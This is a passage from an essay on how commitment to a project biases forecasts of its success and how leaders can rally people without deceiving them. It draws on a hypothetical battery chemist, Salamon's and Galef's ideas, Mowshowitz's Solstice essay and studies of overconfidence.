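This calculation is crude, and nobody has shown that errors carry over from likely events to unlikely ones in this way. But it shows that the right choice for Ines depends on whom she is compared with. She needs a chance above 8% to prefer the battery to her safe project, so she would be right to choose the battery if she were only as biased as a debater, but not if she were as biased as the investigators were about anything.

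How well people keep commitment and forecast apart also depends on the question. Asking whether every behaviour of a neural network has an explanation is more like asking whether a drug works. Whether ARC will find the explanations before broadly superhuman AI arrives is partly a question about a deadline, and people seem to do worst on those. I would therefore trust a researcher's opinion of which ideas are promising more than her opinion of when they will be ready.

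Many alignment researchers care about calibration and practise it, which probably helps, although experience didn't improve the debaters' forecasts. Wentworth lowered his odds despite his commitment, but we can't tell from one person's revisions whether he should have lowered them sooner.

People may also misstate their forecasts to impress others, in a direction that depends on the audience. A founder who wants to impress investors will usually exaggerate her chances. In a community that admires sober forecasts, a researcher may gain more respect by saying 10% than by saying 40%, even if she privately believes 40%. A low public forecast therefore doesn't prove that her hopes haven't influenced her private one.

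The trial investigators had registered dates and targets that other people could check within a few years. Christiano's 10% is much harder to score, but researchers could forecast smaller results, such as whether ARC will explain a particular tiny network by next June. Somebody outside the project could then decide whether it has. With a few hundred such forecasts from many researchers, we could see how inflated their forecasts usually are.

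### Telling the explanations apart

Even if members' predictions of success often failed, we couldn't tell from that record whether attachment to the project had raised their forecasts, optimists had been more likely to join, or members had claimed more confidence than they had. To find out, someone would have to collect forecasts more than once, from people who don't join a project as well as from those who do.

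Suppose a fellowship programme places new researchers on one of two research agendas. Before the placements, it privately asks everyone who considered applying how likely each agenda is to reach certain milestones within a year, and pays them for accuracy. It then randomly assigns the researchers who would be happy with either agenda, and asks them again a week later, before they have had time to learn much. Finally, it looks at the forecasts they put in a public report to funders.

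| Explanation | What the programme would see |
|---|---|
| Selection | Before the placements, people who want to work on an agenda already give it higher odds than people who turned it down. |
| Attachment | After the placements, people's private odds rise for the agenda they were given, compared with the odds from people on the other one. |
| Show | The odds in the public report are higher than the private, paid ones. |

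More than one of these explanations could be true at once. Suppose people who turned down an agenda give its milestones a 20% chance on average, and its researchers do reach 20% of them over the year. Applicants willing to work on the agenda gave them 26% before being placed. A week after placement, those assigned to the agenda privately say 30%, while those assigned to the other agenda still say 26%. In the public report, the agenda's researchers say 40%. Their public forecast is 20 points too high, with 6 points from selection (20% to 26%), 4 from attachment (26% to 30%) and 10 from show (30% to 40%). If a funder blamed attachment for the whole error and had researchers forecast before starting work, that would remove only 4 of the 20 points.

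## Can a leader ask others to believe in a project without misleading them?

Ines can write her excitement about the battery and her estimate of a 10% chance of success on separate pages of a notebook. But she needs another chemist and some money to make the battery, and the people she asks haven't read the notebook. They may assume from her excitement that she expects the project to succeed, and she would benefit from that mistake.

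Salamon's *Believing In* discusses a chief executive of a small business who wants investors to contribute money, or staff to work hard in return for a share of later earnings. People will give more if they overestimate the business's prospects, so he has an incentive to mislead them at their expense.

Suppose Ines offers a chemist named Tom a £200,000 bonus if the battery works, but pays him £15,000 a year less than he could earn elsewhere. Over three years, he gives up £45,000. If the chance of success is 10%, the bonus is worth £20,000 on average, so he should expect to lose £25,000 by accepting. If Ines convinces him that the chance is 60%, he will expect to gain £75,000. He might reasonably accept even at 10% because he wants the battery to exist, but then he would know what he was giving up.

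Salamon adds that this kind of deception harms people outside the deal, because it gives everyone less reason to trust one another. The executive may also find it easiest to deceive others by deceiving himself, and then suffer from his own false beliefs.

A business leader can lead honestly by finding a picture of how the business could work that deserves other people's effort, and holding it clearly enough that they can join in. To tell this apart from deception, Salamon asks whether the leader's statements would still have their intended effect if listeners could see how the leader came to make them.

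### Three ways to ask

Suppose Ines tells Tom, "Join us. We give this a 10% chance." If he could watch her arrive at that figure, he would see her work through the chemistry, look up similar projects and allow for her colleagues' doubts. He would have no reason to feel tricked, so she passes Salamon's test. She would fail it if she thought the chance was 4% but said 10% because a modest number sounds trustworthy.

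"We are going to build this battery" is harder to judge, because it can express an intention or a forecast. Colleagues who know about the 10% chance of success will hear that she has settled on a plan, and they can order equipment and divide up the work. They would do the same if they knew exactly why she said it. But an investor she met ten minutes ago may hear a forecast. If she is counting on that, and he wouldn't invest if he knew she expected to fail, she is deceiving him, even though she used the same words honestly in the laboratory.

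"We will succeed" is usually worse. If Ines says it to make Tom more confident than she is, it will stop working as soon as he sees her real estimate. She also fails the test if her love of the project has convinced her that the sentence is true. She wouldn't be lying, but Tom would trust her forecast less if he saw that wishful thinking had raised it.

Some kinds of influence still work on people who know about them, though. Tom might know that Ines had rehearsed her friendly manner and like her for it anyway. Salamon says that deception "should not" persuade people who can see how it works, so the test probably has to be about how a sensible listener would respond. The test is also hard to apply directly, because nobody can watch another person's reasoning. Ines can approximate it by asking herself whether she would mind if somebody printed her estimate of the project's odds underneath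 what she had just said.

### Too harsh and too lax

Salamon guesses that LessWrong's readers, effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) and "nerds" in general are often too harsh on people who rally others honestly and too lenient with people who deceive them. She thinks the two mistakes are connected because many of these people start from a rule such as never describing your start-up more favourably than a reasonable outsider would. That rule would forbid a baker to say "we're going to open in March, and the ovens will go here", although she is only sharing her plan. People sense that the rule is missing something but can't tell what, so they relax their objection to deception in general. They may then excuse another baker who tells investors that they can't lose.

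This is plausible, but Salamon's examples of excessive strictness are about friendship, and she gives none of people misjudging particular leaders. She believes she has seen LessWrong readers wait to find out whether a conversation would become enjoyable, because they didn't want to pretend that it already was. Someone who brings a newcomer to a group could instead decide to treat him as welcome and vouch for him in front of everyone. This would make it more likely that they all get on, without predicting that they will, and it would still help if the whole group knew the reason for it.

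### Certainty as a pledge

The band described earlier comes from a comment on *Little Echo*, a December 2025 essay by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI. The friends all give the band a 70% chance of succeeding if everybody stays, and each will leave if their estimate falls below 50%. The commenter worries that estimates fluctuate for no good reason.

Suppose a band's four members need to stay together for a year, and each will quit if their estimate of the band's chance of success falls below 50%. Each makes a fresh estimate every month, which varies randomly around 70% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A member has only about a 2% chance of dropping below 50% in any given month, but there is a 67% chance that at least one of them does so during the year, even if nothing has gone wrong with the band. The band's real chance of success is therefore about 23%,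 so they shouldn't start.

Now suppose they all say "I'm certain we'll succeed", and each of them then stays in the band unless their estimate falls below 40%, because going back on the claim would be embarrassing. The chance that all four last the year rises to 94%, and the band's chance of success rises to 66%. The commenter thinks a promise to stay might be less convincing than a claim of certainty, because it means promising to act against one's own interests later, whereas someone who really was certain would have no reason to leave. Even if the others suspect exaggeration, they know the speaker won't want to admit being wrong.

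If so, the members may pass Salamon's test with one another. Each can see why the others claim to be certain, and the claims still hold the band together. But a small record label that took those claims literally would be misled.

The commenter recognises that exaggerated certainty may lead other people to make bad investments or misunderstand the music industry. If every group exaggerates, they all gain some trust, but it becomes harder for everyone to find out what is true. The commenter admits to being uncomfortable when people say inaccurate things for social reasons, which may have influenced this argument.

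All four members may also stay in a band that each has decided isn't worth the effort, because they think saying so would be a betrayal. i2Insights' *Cultivating epistemic humility in research teams* describes similar problems among scientists, a "confidence trap" (pressure to sound certain) and a "silence trap" (social pressure that suppresses useful doubts).

After a while, the members may not know what they privately think. Andreassen, Frith and Yon found that changes in how people communicate their confidence to others can change how confident they are when alone. A guitarist who says "I'm certain" every week to keep the others from leaving may stop noticing when he should lower his own estimate.

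Replies to the commenter suggest the friends could coordinate openly. They could look for a way to keep everyone together, count the value of trying it, and not start the band if they still estimate that it isn't worthwhile. One reply mentions assurance contracts, which bind each person only if enough others sign. Each member could agree, if all four sign, to put £1,000 into a shared account and lose it by leaving within the year. If losing the money is as unpleasant as the embarrassment, the band has the same 66% chance of success. Anyone can say they have lost faith without breaking the agreement, and if all four have, they can take their money back and stop.

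A plain promise to stay is as quick as claiming to be certain of success, and it avoids a contract, which friends might find insulting. The commenter may be right that some people's promises to stay are hard to believe, but it is hard to see why the same people would be more believable when they claim to be certain of success.

### "I believe that we will win"

Mowshowitz wrote *Little Echo* after the 2025 Secular Solstice in Berkeley, a gathering where people sing and reflect. Its theme was "I don't think we're going to make it", meaning that humanity probably won't survive advanced AI. Mowshowitz says that he and Raymond Arnold, who ran the event, both believe this, though Mowshowitz also thinks that things could easily go either way. Yet he writes that the middle of the event included a defiant echo, "I believe that we will win." He remembers the sentence from an advertisement for the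 US men's football team at the 2014 World Cup, which he notes the team didn't win.

At the end of the essay, he says that the odds are bad, that he acts accordingly, and that he still hears the sentence in his head. He passes Salamon's test because a reader who finds it moving already knows what he thinks of the odds. Someone who put the sentence by itself in a fundraising letter probably wouldn't pass.

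One commenter on the essay compares it with Yudkowsky's maxim, "Beliefs are for being true. Use them for nothing else." Yudkowsky says that someone who needs a good thing to happen should use a plan. *Beliefs Are For True Things* spells out the principle that people shouldn't believe things because they are useful, sound nice or would be good if true. Mowshowitz would be breaking this rule if he meant "I believe that we will win" as a forecast. The commenter thinks the community still has to work out how believing in something fits with the rest of its ideas.

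The maxim and the sentence seem compatible as long as Mowshowitz's odds match the evidence. He still expects to be the underdog, and he describes returning to his computer almost every day to follow and argue about events, so he has something like a plan. He would break the maxim if repeating the sentence made him think victory was likely. The results from Andreassen and colleagues give anyone who sings such things with others a reason to check now and then whether this has happened to them.

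Another reader replied with *i have hope*, which defines hope as thinking that winning is possible and that it is worth working to make it more likely. "I have hope" is less stirring than "I believe that we will win", but a stranger is less likely to mistake it for a forecast.

### Sounding sure and being sure

Galef used to assume that leaders had to choose between seeing things accurately and inspiring people. In Clearer Thinking's *Scout and Soldier Mindsets* (2021), an interview about her book, she says she changed her mind after separating two kinds of confidence. Epistemic confidence is how certain someone is that a claim is true. Social confidence is self-assurance, which people show by speaking confidently, having good posture, seeming relaxed and taking charge. She argues that social confidence makes people trust and follow a leader, and that epistemic confidence has little effect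 on whether they do.

Galef's main example is Bezos, who was open with Amazon's investors about the poor odds. He estimated that about 10% of internet start-ups succeeded, and put Amazon's chances at 30% because he thought he was talented and had a good idea. Galef looked for everything that early investors had said about why they backed him anyway. They mentioned his passion, energy and knowledge of the market. One venture capitalist decided to do business with him after seeing him bounce down the steps of Amazon's headquarters.

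These comments show that some people will invest after hearing poor odds. We would need to hear from those who turned Bezos down to know how many investors the odds put off. People who backed a hugely successful company may also remember its founder as more impressive than he seemed at the time.

Econlib's *Drop Your Intellectual Defenses* describes an experiment that Galef cites, in which law students argued a randomly assigned side of a practice court case. Like the debaters, the students became confident that their side was right, but their confidence didn't help them persuade the judge. This is better evidence that a speaker doesn't need to be certain to be persuasive. However, the result may not apply to a founder's investors, who, unlike the judge, may hear only one side.

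In *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (2012), Anderson, Brion, Moore and colleagues found across several studies that overconfident people gained higher status in both short-lived and longer-lasting groups. They also found that overconfidence produced a characteristic pattern of behaviour, which fits Galef's claim that people respond to a speaker's manner. But the studies complicate her advice, because the manner came from overrating oneself, and the results don't show that a person with an accurate view of her chances can behave the same way. Bezos apparently could, but Ines might need a lot of practice.

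In the earlier studies, other people were unlikely to find out how able someone really was. *When overconfidence is revealed to others* tests what happens when they do, and reports that group members still viewed overconfident people positively. This suggests that exaggeration may not ruin a leader's reputation even after it is exposed, though investors who have lost their savings may be less forgiving than members of an experimental group.

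Social confidence can also mislead people even when every word is true. Spencer Greenberg, who interviews Galef, suggests that a founder can say "our goal is to be the best in the world" instead of "we're going to be the best in the world". He says the first sentence is completely honest and that listeners barely notice the difference. But if so, the honest version will leave them almost as overconfident, and a founder who chooses it for that reason fails Salamon's test. Galef mentions someone, apparently an early colleague of Musk's, who said Musk couldn't conceive of failing. If Musk really gave his companies a 10% chance of success, that person got the wrong idea of the odds from his manner.

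Greenberg also advises people to find something they fully believe and say it confidently, which is safer. Ines, for example, can be sure of how hard she will work. According to one reader's notes on *The Scout Mindset*, listeners accept uncertainty about the world more easily than uncertainty that seems to be the speaker's own. So Tom may respond better to "one in twenty ideas like this has worked, and we'll know much more after fifty cells" than to "I'm honestly not sure". Before he quits his job, she could ask him what chance he thinks the battery has. If he says 50%, he has misunderstood her, and she should correct him even if her words were accurate.

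Ines also has to keep Tom informed. He accepted a smaller salary on the understanding that the chance of success was 10%, so he has a strong claim to hear when it changes. A review in Inside Higher Ed says that Galef's approach is trickier to apply between people than in one person's own thinking, and that people resist changing position if others will treat it as surrender. Ines may worry that her team will think she has given up if she lowers her odds from 10% to 6%. She can make this easier by sharing her stopping rule with them at the start.

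### What funders, employers and friends reward

Even a careful funder can penalize honest applicants. Suppose all applicants have a true 10% chance of success, but most claim 30%. A funder who has learned this will divide every claim by three. If Ines says 10%, the funder will put her chance at about 3%, and she will probably lose the grant. If she claims 30%, the funder will correctly infer 10%, but she will mislead Tom and everybody else who hears the claim. The funder could help by checking how each applicant's earlier forecasts turned out.

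Investors may have good reasons to pay attention to how a founder speaks. A book review on Bayesian Investor Blog (2009) reports that venture capitalists' investments did better when they had nonverbal information about the entrepreneurs than when they evaluated written presentations alone. A founder who knows her business well may sound more at ease discussing it. But once founders know that investors reward this, those who know the least about their businesses have the strongest reason to rehearse sounding at ease.

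Hiring creates the same temptation. Workplace Insight (2019) describes an experiment in which more than 900 people recruited online each watched a video of a student in a mock job interview and rated the student's competence. Students from higher social classes tended to be more overconfident, and the judges mistook this for greater competence. An organisation that makes this mistake when hiring will pass over people who describe their abilities accurately, then rely on the people it did hire to forecast its projects. If Ines wants a chemist who can tell when an electrolyte is failing, she would do better to give applicants some old test data and ask them to predict the results.

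Even when no money is involved, a close community can reward people for blurring the difference between belief and support. The Clearer Thinking interview mentions Robin Hanson's comparison of beliefs to clothes, which people choose partly to show what kind of person they are. If everyone Ines's friends admire thinks her battery is promising, they may feel out of place giving it a 5% chance of success. Some of them may also want her to support their own projects next year. So when a friend tells her "15%", he may mean that he likes her and hopes the battery works.

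He could tell her instead that he expects the battery to fail but will spend a weekend every month helping her build it. The community could make this easier by collecting offers of help by name, so that Ines knows who is coming on Saturday, and collecting forecasts anonymously, since she doesn't need to know who said 5%.
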